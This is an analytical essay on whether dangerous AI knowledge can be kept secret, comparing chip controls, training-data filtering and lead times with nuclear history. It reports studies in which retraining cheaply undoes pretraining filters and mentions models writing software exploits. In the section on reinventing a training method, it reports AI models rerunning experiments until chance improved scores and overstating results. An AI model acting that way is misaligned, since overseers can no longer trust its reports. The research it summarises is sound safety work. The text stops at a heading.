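Current models may give more practical help than the 2025 trial suggests. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites evidence that they can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. This does not show that a novice would succeed, and evidence from real laboratories is thin. Two earlier laboratory studies listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) had only 8 and 10 participants. Repeating the larger 2025 trial with newer models would be informative. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a repeat found a fivefold effect.

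If AI does replace more of the missing skill, publishing a dangerous protocol will become riskier, because more readers will be able to follow it.

### Governing chips like uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that governments could control AI chips in many of the ways they control uranium. Data, methods and skilled people are hard to track, but chips are physical objects that officials can count. Training a frontier model takes so many chips that the data center can use as much electricity as a small city. Only one user at a time can use a chip's computing power, and its owner can cut that user off. Very few companies make advanced chips, and some steps in production depend on a single firm. By contrast, 6 to 59 manufacturers make each dual-use item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries coordinate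 their nuclear export rules.

Governments keep records of uranium from the mine to the enrichment plant, and inspectors check them. Sastry and colleagues suggest similar records for chips, with a unique identifier for each chip and a record of the data centre where it ends up. They note that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing.

A centrifuge plant makes a limited amount of enriched uranium, and each kilogram can go into only one bomb. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that releasing a model's weights has no obvious nuclear parallel, because people who download the model don't need the chips that trained it.

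Chips are also harder to detect in transit because they don't emit radiation, which helps border officials find uranium and plutonium and lets inspectors identify them. Inspectors can also tell a good deal about uranium's purpose from how enriched it is, but they have no similar way to judge a chip's purpose. Some dangerous models may also need few chips. Sastry and colleagues expect that specialised biological models could use little compute to identify new pathogens, and they don't think chip controls could reliably restrict such models.

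Controls on chips may also seem unfair to countries that don't make them. Under "Chips for Peace", a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe that Hatz reviews, member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and restrict chip supplies to countries that stay out. Other researchers in her review warn that such a group could deepen the divide between rich and poor countries. Many governments already make this complaint about nuclear rules.

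### What it takes to train a model and to run one

How much protection chips give depends on what someone wants to do with them. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to a company disclosure discussed in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reader replied that the company's largest models may have used more. The research group Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

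Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 94 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, or roughly 43,000 chips for 90 days. This estimate uses Sastry and colleagues' assumptions that an H100 can do 990 trillion operations a second and that a training run achieves about 30 per cent of that. At the rental price they used, $5.60 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $520 million. Newer chips are faster, so a company would need fewer of them.

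Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a finished model takes "perhaps only a few dozen chips". If that means 40 chips, someone who steals or downloads the weights can run the model on about a thousandth of the hardware needed to train it.

The cost of training an equally good model from scratch also falls quickly. The table assumes that better methods cut the necessary compute by two-thirds each year, the rate that both Aschenbrenner and the treaty drafters use. It holds the chip and rental price constant.

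| Years from now | Operations needed | H100 chips for a 90-day run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 43,000 | $520 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 14,000 | $175 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 | $58 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,600 | $19 million |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 530 | $6.5 million |

If computing performance per dollar keeps doubling every two to two and a half years, the final figure would fall further, to around $2 million. Improvements in method would take about three and a half years to match the 50-fold gain from centrifuges.

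The cost of running a model of a given ability is falling even faster. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of the investor Nathan Benaich's annual report, puts the fall at about 47 per cent every quarter since 2023. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost about $80 in a year and $6 in two years.

These falling costs help people who want to match an old model more than people who want to build the best one. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a developer that wants to lead needs more chips each year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The training run in the example would cost about a twentieth of that. Companies also need chips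 to serve customers and to run the experiments that lead to better methods.

The table's figures also depend on the developer knowing the latest methods. A developer who knew only today's methods would still need 10²⁶ operations in four years. Keeping methods secret therefore makes the chip bottleneck last longer, much as keeping centrifuge designs secret helps keep enriched uranium scarce. A thief who learned which experiments had worked could also avoid paying for most of the failed ones.

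Rules that apply only above a fixed amount of compute go out of date for the same reason. In 2023 the US government planned to make cloud companies identify foreign customers who bought enough compute for a run of 10²⁶ operations, more than anyone had yet used. According to Epoch AI, Grok-3 was the first model known to pass that level, in February 2025. If many of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below it, such a rule would miss some of the most capable models in the world. backslashN worries about proposed agreements that would let developers publish their methods on the assumption that inspectors were watching every data centre able to use those methods.

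Once a model's weights are public, a shortage of chips does little to stop a criminal, who needs only one copy and can rent the hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, worked out how to break into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. A government that wants a million copies of a model to do research or run cyberattacks still needs huge data centres. Scarce chips, unlike scarce fissile material, therefore mainly restrain large users.

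### What Chinese companies built with fewer chips

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has several times changed which chips the rules cover. The restrictions give some idea of how well a chip bottleneck works in practice. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, writes that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in chip supply.

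Enforcement is imperfect. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Sastry and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad or use larger numbers of weaker chips. Renting is possible partly because many chips belong to businesses other than the largest AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025.

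Despite having a much smaller share of the world's compute, Chinese companies have stayed fairly close to the leaders. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, about six to seven months behind the best closed models. In July, another Chinese company, Moonshot, had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model strong enough to set off a political argument in Washington. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation.

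In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) thinks distillation accounts for less of China's progress than many American officials believe. He attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in how the company used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. He also says Moonshot did its own work on getting many AI agents to cooperate. He expects that stopping distillation would slow Chinese companies but not halt them.

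Nobody knows how close Chinese companies would be if they had been free to buy as many chips as they wanted, so the current lag doesn't prove that the chip controls have failed. Without the controls, the lag might have been shorter or gone altogether. Comparing the best models also reveals little about how many copies each country can run. That number will matter more if AI agents do much of the research, and the world's capacity to run them is growing fast. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that this capacity grew nearly twice as much as raw computing power did.

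The controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, and Sastry and colleagues warn that a separate Chinese supply chain would eventually leave other governments with less influence. They expect chip controls to affect when people get a dangerous ability more than whether they get it. They would use the most powerful models to build defences during the delay, while those models still depend on hardware governments can find and count.

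## Whether dangerous AI knowledge can be separated from useful AI

Limits on chips hold back useful AI as much as dangerous AI, because both run on the same hardware. Secrecy could be more selective than chip limits if developers could withhold the dangerous knowledge and still publish or sell the rest. This is easy with a hydrogen bomb blueprint, which has only one use. A protocol for making a virus more contagious has a few uses, such as helping health officials recognise a dangerous strain.

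A method that makes an AI model reason better helps it with many tasks, including diagnosing diseases, repairing software and breaking into computer systems. In AI, the hazardous knowledge is often the product itself, because customers pay for the same general ability that an attacker wants.

Moonshot provided an example in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it made by giving Kimi K3 much more reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task at once. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports "consistent gains in every domain". Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company found the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as this training increased. Maier adds that nobody had deliberately trained it to hack, which seems to conflict with his report that the training included security tasks. Still, most of the improvement remained when Moonshot removed the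 security material.

### Nuclear knowledge was never cleanly divided

AI and nuclear weapons differ less sharply in this respect than the blueprint example suggests. The graphite measurements that Szilard wanted to hide would have helped anyone build a reactor, whether to make plutonium or electricity, and centrifuges enrich uranium for power stations as well as for bombs. Governments could not have kept all of this secret without giving up nuclear power.

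Governments could keep nuclear weapon design secret because civilians hardly need it. For knowledge that civilian and military programs shared, they relied on controlling the nuclear material, whose enrichment level helps inspectors judge its purpose. A model's score on a hacking test doesn't indicate how the model will be used, because a company using it to find flaws in its own software also wants a high score.

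Governments could therefore separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge in some of nuclear science, but not in most of it. AI may be similar, and several teams have tested how much dangerous knowledge they can remove from a model without damaging the rest of what it knows.

### Removing dual-use biology from a language model

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep a language model from learning biology that might help with weapons. They listed terms common in papers on such topics. Their strict filter dropped every document containing at least two of them, about 8 per cent of the pre-training text. A milder version used a small AI classifier in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training. They trained several models from scratch on filtered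 or unfiltered text, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights).

The researchers tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the standard test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a second version, in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. Filtering caused no measurable loss in general knowledge or in ordinary school and college biology.

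The filter's effect was also unusually hard to undo. Developers more often train a finished model to refuse dangerous questions or suppress what it knows, but anyone with the weights can usually reverse that training. O'Brien and colleagues tested suppression methods for comparison and found that they soon failed, even when the team retrained the models on ordinary encyclopaedia articles. Those articles did not affect the filtered models, which also withstood deliberate retraining on about 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant science, more than ten times as much as the alternatives withstood.

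One such retraining run still costs only about $50 if the attacker already has suitable text, according to Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. O'Brien and colleagues agree that computing power would not stop an attacker who had got that far, but they think obtaining the text might. The collection they used, a fairly harmless substitute for weapons knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to produce along with its tests. A filter may therefore protect best when the dangerous documents are secret or scattered, and much less when they are public and easy to collect.

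A model can also use information it wasn't trained on if it is given that information later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a paper's abstract, the models answered questions about the paper well, so a model that can search the web could look up some of what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the user could have done the same search, and so gains little from the model. This argument is more convincing for an expert than for a novice, who may find the right paper and not understand it. Adding a suppression method prevented the models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

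### Leaving viruses out of biological models

Developers have used the same approach on specialised biological models. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) introduced a model that learned from 9 trillion base pairs of DNA, much as a language model learns from text. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that this weakened the model's predictions about human viruses. When asked to write the DNA of such viruses, Evo 2 produced only random sequences, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*.

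But Evo 2's weights are public, so other people can train it further. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) did this and restored part of the missing ability at low cost. The restored ability extended to close relatives of the viruses used in the further training, but much less to more distant groups. They also found that the original model already contained some information useful for predicting how mutations affect human viruses, although its training data did not include those viruses.

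Evo 2's developers released no unfiltered version, so outsiders could not tell how good the model would have been without the filter. Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison for a different family of models, which learn from proteins. They trained the models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. One test scored how well each model's predictions of the effects of mutations matched laboratory measurements, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match in ranking. The table shows how much the score rose from the smallest model to the largest.

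| Training data | Gain on viral proteins | Gain on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| All proteins | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| Viral proteins removed | 0.071 | 0.231 |

Increasing model size improved the filtered models almost as much as the unfiltered ones on ordinary proteins, but only about a third as much on viral proteins. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, so a developer would not necessarily lose this kind of control by building a bigger model. When the team removed only some virus families, the models got worse mostly at those families.

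Restoring the lost performance cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The price rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. They conclude that filtering isn't enough by itself and developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. Controlling the data would be difficult because most of the relevant protein sequences are already public. Their tests measured predictions about proteins, and nobody yet knows how changes in those scores relate to the risk of an attack.

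### Removing hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking was less successful. The company planned to let anyone download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but said it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). Maier reports that Moonshot removed security-related material from both the general training data and the reinforcement-learning tasks, but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

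It then compared the result with a version that had trained on everything, including the security material. Each version had three attempts to write a working attack on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system, using the program, its source code and a short hint. The version trained on everything succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 81 per cent for the released version. The older Kimi K3 scored 33.3 per cent, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

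The new training would have added about 57 points to the older model's score if the security material had been left in. Removing that material cut the gain by 9.5 points, or one-sixth, but it doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. That might matter to an attacker who needs one particular break-in to work. But anyone who wanted a higher-scoring model could use another open-weight one, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 per cent according to Moonshot.

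Moonshot ran the test itself, and it removed security material less thoroughly than *Deep Ignorance* did, because it started from Kimi K3, which had presumably already learned a good deal about computer security. A model that had never seen any security material might have done worse. The experiment therefore showed that removing such material late in training left most of the model's hacking ability in place, but not how much of that ability a developer could remove by starting from scratch.

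### Specific facts and general skill

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the biology filters probably worked better than earlier filters because the tests mostly required specific facts. When other teams removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, such as a result in virology. It would not remove a general tendency, such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, because a model needs no particular fact to behave that way.

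Hacking is a skill rather than a tendency, but much of what it requires is also spread across the training data. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, guess what will go wrong, test the guess and try again when it fails. A programmer does the same to fix a bug. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that Kimi K3 trailed the best closed models more in reliability than in basic security knowledge. It was worse at keeping a long operation coherent, adapting to setbacks and turning partial progress into a finished attack. Companies that sell programming assistants want to improve these same abilities.

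Kimi K3 is also the best evidence that a model can be good at many things without being an equally good hacker. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that in July it came close to the leading American models on popular tests but was far behind them at hacking. The gap did not last. Three months later, further general training had raised Moonshot's hacking score from 33 to 81 per cent, even with the security material removed.

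Biology has skills of this kind too. In the 2025 laboratory trial, many novices failed because they chose the wrong materials. Helping with such choices takes ordinary laboratory knowledge, most of which remains after a filter removes papers on dangerous viruses. O'Brien and colleagues tested factual knowledge, so their results are little evidence of whether a filtered model could still usefully guide laboratory work. If the remaining barrier to a biological weapon is mainly practical judgement, filtering out facts will reduce the risk less than the test scores suggest.

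### Outputs can be filtered, but training methods cannot be sorted by use

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can leave the dangerous knowledge in the model and block requests and answers about a forbidden subject. *Protein Set Transformer* notes that the public website for AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein shapes, blocks predictions for certain viral proteins. Such filters miss some requests, and O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filters will ever stop every attack. Filtering is at least possible, though, because an answer has a subject that a filter can recognise.

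Developers can also separate dangerous knowledge from the model and give only trusted users access to it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter its training data, then let approved users' models retrieve the missing material from a database. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training technique that confines dual-use knowledge to a small group of parameters. The developer can delete these before releasing the model to the public and keep a complete version for approved users. Both methods are better suited to facts about viruses than to hacking skills such as persistence and judgement.

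Training methods are different because they aren't specific to one subject. The same reinforcement-learning code can train a model on proofs, drug molecules or break-ins. Developers can choose the data and tasks, as Moonshot did, but someone else who learns the method can choose different ones. A list of dangerous experiments like the one in biology would therefore miss most of the methods that make models more dangerous.

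A few AI methods have a narrow purpose, and researchers can treat them much as biologists treat a dangerous protocol. Maiwald and colleagues recognised that their paper might be an information hazard, since it shows how little it takes to undo a safeguard. They published the finding so that developers would not rely on filtering alone, but withheld the models, the removed data and the code for restoring it.

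Governments have also tried to separate dangerous AI from useful AI by its use. In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware (harmful software) and restricting exports of AI tools for discovering software flaws. A rule like this can cover a product built for hacking, but it is much harder to apply to a general model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which can do the same work without being sold for that purpose. A ban on exporting every model that can find flaws would also cover many ordinary programming assistants.

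The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids this difficulty by restricting general research and allowing most work on specific uses, the reverse of biology's approach. This makes sense if general ability is the main hazard, but it would also hold back the research that would most improve AI for medicine and software.

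## How long secrets last before others find them

A developer that can't separate a dangerous training method from a useful one can still keep the whole method secret. This gives it lead time, the period in which it has the knowledge and others don't. A leak, a theft, or rediscovery by another group working independently can end that period. Better security makes leaks and thefts less likely, but not rediscovery.

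### Nuclear ideas that several countries had

Physicists in three countries thought of the plutonium bomb within about a year. According to Ord, the Americans had the idea in May 1940, the Germans in July and the British in early 1941, all before anyone in their own country had isolated plutonium. The Soviet Union never had the idea independently and learned of it from spies in 1943.

How quickly others rediscover a secret depends on what they already know. Before physicists knew about fission, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau seem to have thought of a neutron chain reaction, in 1933 and 1934. After the news of fission broke in 1939, three more physicists thought of it within about a week. Publishing a related discovery can therefore lead others to a secret within days, even if it has lasted for years.

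Some ideas took much longer, even though they look simple in hindsight. In July 1939 Szilard worked out the best layout for a reactor, with spheres of uranium spaced in a lattice inside the moderator. German physicists didn't try a lattice until February 1945. Soviet physicists considered only an even mixture of uranium and moderator, which they calculated would need enriched uranium. In 1943 spies reported that the Americans and British were working on reactors with natural uranium. Learning that a solution existed was enough for the Soviet physicists to look again and find the lattice almost immediately.

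Ord also lists when the first five nuclear powers had each kind of bomb:

| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 |
| Hydrogen bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 |

The Soviet test of 1953 got most of its power from fission, and the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb came in 1955.

The gaps in the table are longer than the secrets lasted, because each country also had to decide it wanted a bomb and build the plants to make one. Ord thinks that even a project as secure as Los Alamos would keep its key ideas secret for a much shorter time, between two months and two years after each breakthrough.

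### Proof that a bomb works

At first, nobody knew whether a bomb was affordable. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate that a chain reaction would need 44 tons of the rare uranium isotope, or 13 tons with a neutron-reflecting shell. Nine months later, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Britain estimated "a pound or two". The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. A 1941 British report estimated that a plant able to make ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times as much.

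Ord compares a government in this position to a bidder in an auction where even the losers pay their bids. Proof that another country had built a bomb removed the risk of spending the money for nothing, but the United States couldn't use its bomb without giving its rivals that proof.

The December 2026 warnings about encryption created a similar problem. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. OpenAI and Anthropic also said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, which gives rivals some idea where to look. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the difficulty of warning the public without causing panic or helping adversaries.

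### The *Progressive* case

The main principle of the hydrogen bomb stayed out of public view for 28 years. Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam devised it in 1951. In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist and activist with little training in physics and no security clearance, worked it out for an article in *The Progressive*. According to *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021), he interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopaedia articles, including one by Teller.

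The government sued to stop the magazine from printing the article. It accepted that the scientific information was already public, but argued that Morland had revealed concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another" (quoted in Zhang and Henderson). The judge somewhat reluctantly granted a preliminary ban. The government later dropped the case, and the magazine published the article.

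The lawsuit may have revealed more than the article did, because readers had no easy way to tell whether an amateur's drawings were right until the government went to court to suppress them. Wilson lists this among the puzzles the case exposed, along with whether something Morland could work out had really been a secret.

By 1979 all five countries in Ord's table had hydrogen bombs, so the secret had stayed hidden from the public much longer than from other states. Keeping it from the public for 28 years could count as a success to someone mainly worried about terrorists, but not to someone worried about the Soviet Union, which had a true hydrogen bomb within about four years of Teller and Ulam's idea.

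### What the Pentagon expected

A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, guessed that tightly controlled military information stays secret for about five years on average, but it advised against relying on more than one year for anything vital. It gave no data for either figure. Its members included Teller, who had supported Szilard's campaign for secrecy three decades earlier.

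The task force said that secrets are lost through rediscovery as well as through spies and leaks. A capable group can easily work out some kinds of technical information for itself once it decides the effort is worthwhile, the task force wrote. Its example was the hydrogen bomb, which Britain and China soon developed despite elaborate American and Soviet secrecy. It also thought secrecy was more effective against friendly countries and incompetent enemies than against a determined adversary.

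Its members wanted the Pentagon to keep detailed designs and manufacturing techniques secret, open up most research, and cut the amount of classified technical information by perhaps 90 per cent. They warned that a lead would last only if the leader followed each advance with another. Applied to AI, this advice would favour guarding weights and the details of large training runs over general ideas. But the two are harder to separate in AI, because a company can put a research idea into a product within months.

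Outside researchers rediscovered a mathematical secret held by GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, in about the time the task force would have predicted. Public-key cryptography lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. James Ellis of GCHQ realised by 1970 that this was possible, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ told nobody outside the intelligence world and did not acknowledge the work until 1997. The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and three others announced essentially the same method as Cocks's in 1977. Both groups apparently worked without help from a leak. The idea had stayed secret for about six years and the method for four.

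### How the number of rivals affects lead time

A simple model illustrates why secrets last longer in some fields than in others. Suppose that *n* rivals are looking for an idea and each finds it at an average rate of *r* times a year. Suppose also that *m* people hold the secret and each leaks it at a rate of *s* times a year. If these events are independent and equally likely at any moment, their rates add up, and the average wait for the first one is

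expected lead time = 1 / (*nr* + *ms*)

The numbers below are invented. A single rival takes four years on average to find the idea (*r* = 0.25), and each holder has roughly a 1-in-400 chance of leaking it in any year (*s* = 0.0025).

| People who hold the secret | Lead over one rival | Lead over ten rivals |
|---|---|---|
| None who would ever leak | 4 years | 4.8 months |
| 100 | 2 years | 4.4 months |
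| 1,000 | 4.4 months | 2.4 months |

If 100 people at a developer know a secret, preventing every leak could double the developer's lead over a single rival, but would add only 13 days if it had ten rivals. Strict security is therefore most valuable when few others could find the secret themselves.

The lead times are averages, and chance makes individual cases vary widely. A secret with an expected life of four years still has a 22 per cent chance of being discovered in the first year.

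People who disagree about AI secrecy would also count rivals differently. Aschenbrenner is mainly concerned with Chinese developers, so his *n* is fairly small. If another American company rediscovers a method, the lead he cares about continues, but that company's employees might also leak the method. Someone who wants to keep AI research from every developer must count every capable group in the world, which makes the expected lead much shorter.

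Real discoveries don't come at a steady rate. The news of fission suddenly made the chain reaction much easier to think of, and a demonstration can have the same effect. Rivals also aren't independent, since people with similar training may all miss the same idea, as the wartime teams did with centrifuges. Ten similar rivals may therefore take longer than the model predicts.

### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek's R1

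OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and product reviews. That August, two master's students at Brown University published their own version of the model. They wanted to prove that a malicious person could easily do the same, according to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, criticised OpenAI's months-long delay by comparing it with computer security, where researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw.

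The two students who reproduced the model OpenAI had withheld did not have to rediscover anything important, because OpenAI had already described its approach and released a small version. Their work showed that withholding an inexpensive model achieves little once the method is public, though two students could not afford to reproduce a frontier model.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers can't justify publishing a risky result by saying that someone else will soon publish it anyway. If everyone reasoned this way, the field would publish everything, so they think a researcher should ask what rule the whole field ought to follow. They also point out that publication most helps people who can use a discovery but couldn't make it themselves. Several AI companies might find a method within months of each other, but criminals could go without it for years if none of the companies published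 it.

OpenAI's reasoning models were a better test of how long a method stays secret. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, in January 2025. How far distillation explains R1 is disputed, but DeepSeek published an account of its training method along with the weights, so other developers could copy the approach without finding it for themselves. The secret probably lasted longer than 130 days, because OpenAI must have had the method before it released the preview.

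### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) defines an open-weight model's lag as the time between its release and the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score. The scores come from an index that puts models from different years on a common scale.

| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights became public |
|---|---|
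| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 days |

The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

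Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months on its own index since January 2026, and Barry finds a lag of 6 to 7 months in hacking (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests may be a better guide to real ability.

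These lags measure how long others took to build an equally good model, not how long any particular method stayed secret. A rival may have known a method for months while it trained its model or waited for chips, so the secret may have lasted less time than the lag. But Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make their true lead longer. A rival can also match a score with a quite different method, without discovering the original one. Still, a lead of several months is much shorter than the one or two years Aschenbrenner wants for safety work.

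### Two AI models that failed to reinvent a training method

One recent experiment suggests that rediscovering an AI method can be hard. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the paper on this method or could use the internet. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing one.

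Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. A generous reading would put this at 35 per cent, but its method made training much slower, and it seems to have copied existing techniques. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results. A company using them to search for a rival's secret would have had to check everything they reported.

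Knowing the method was not enough to reproduce its result. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra had evidently memorised details of the paper and rebuilt part of the method. This gave it the best score of any model tested, but it still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to use the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 did not match the published result even when the researchers gave it the paper. Making an AI method work may therefore take something like the tacit knowledge that laboratory work requires, and a thief who steals a description of a method may need time to benefit from it.

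The experiment is weak evidence about how long companies can keep secrets from each other. It covered only one method, and each model had a small budget, whereas a leading developer has many expert researchers who can use AI and run many searches at once. In the lead-time model, each attempt had a low *r*, but a rival can make many attempts. Owen and Bye also report that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

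### Whether AI will expose weapons secrets sooner

AI may find weapons secrets faster than it finds training methods, because some of them are cheaper to check. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos, compares the cost of human and AI searches for a way to break codes. Six experts might need a year and about a million dollars to produce one promising idea for factoring large numbers, a problem whose difficulty protects much of today's encryption. AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars.

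If a thousand attempts cost $300, each costs 30 cents, so an AI attempt could be about three million times less likely to succeed than the experts' idea and still be equally good value. This works only if a computer can quickly reject the failures. Anyone can check a proposed factorisation by multiplying the factors, but checking a new training method means training a model with it, which helps explain why Epoch AI's test was so much harder.

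Generous and his co-authors list other military problems with answers that are easy to check, including the design of shaped charges, which focus the force of an explosion. The first plutonium bomb depended on them. In November 2025 the three researchers knew of no AI discovery that could undermine American military superiority. About a year later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced their discoveries about encryption. The companies did not say in their joint statement whether they found the same weaknesses, so it is not clear that one rediscovered the other's secret. But both succeeded in the same field within a few months.

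AI could also assemble secrets from public information, as Morland did. Generous and colleagues cite research on new materials which found that discoveries came much later, sometimes by more than a decade, when the people who knew the relevant ideas were only distantly connected. The Manhattan Project deliberately created such gaps by telling most workers only what their jobs required. An AI model trained on the literature of every field can combine ideas from people who have never met. Secrets that consist mainly of a clever combination of published facts are therefore likely to be discovered sooner than they used to be.

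Other nuclear secrets are better protected. Some weapons data come from nuclear tests, and reading published work can't replace unpublished measurements. Someone could use an AI model to design a bomb, but they couldn't be sure the design worked without expensive experiments, and they would still need fissile material to build it. A new way to break encryption has much less protection, because its discoverer can test it on a computer and, with enough compute, start using it immediately.

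## What Soviet spies gained, and what stealing AI research would gain

A rival can steal a secret instead of waiting to rediscover it. By one Soviet estimate, Soviet spies delivered about 10,000 pages from the American and British atomic projects. Soviet weapons scientists began to talk to historians in the late 1980s, and Russia later declassified many of their papers, so historians can compare what the spies sent with what Soviet physicists already knew.

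### What the spies delivered

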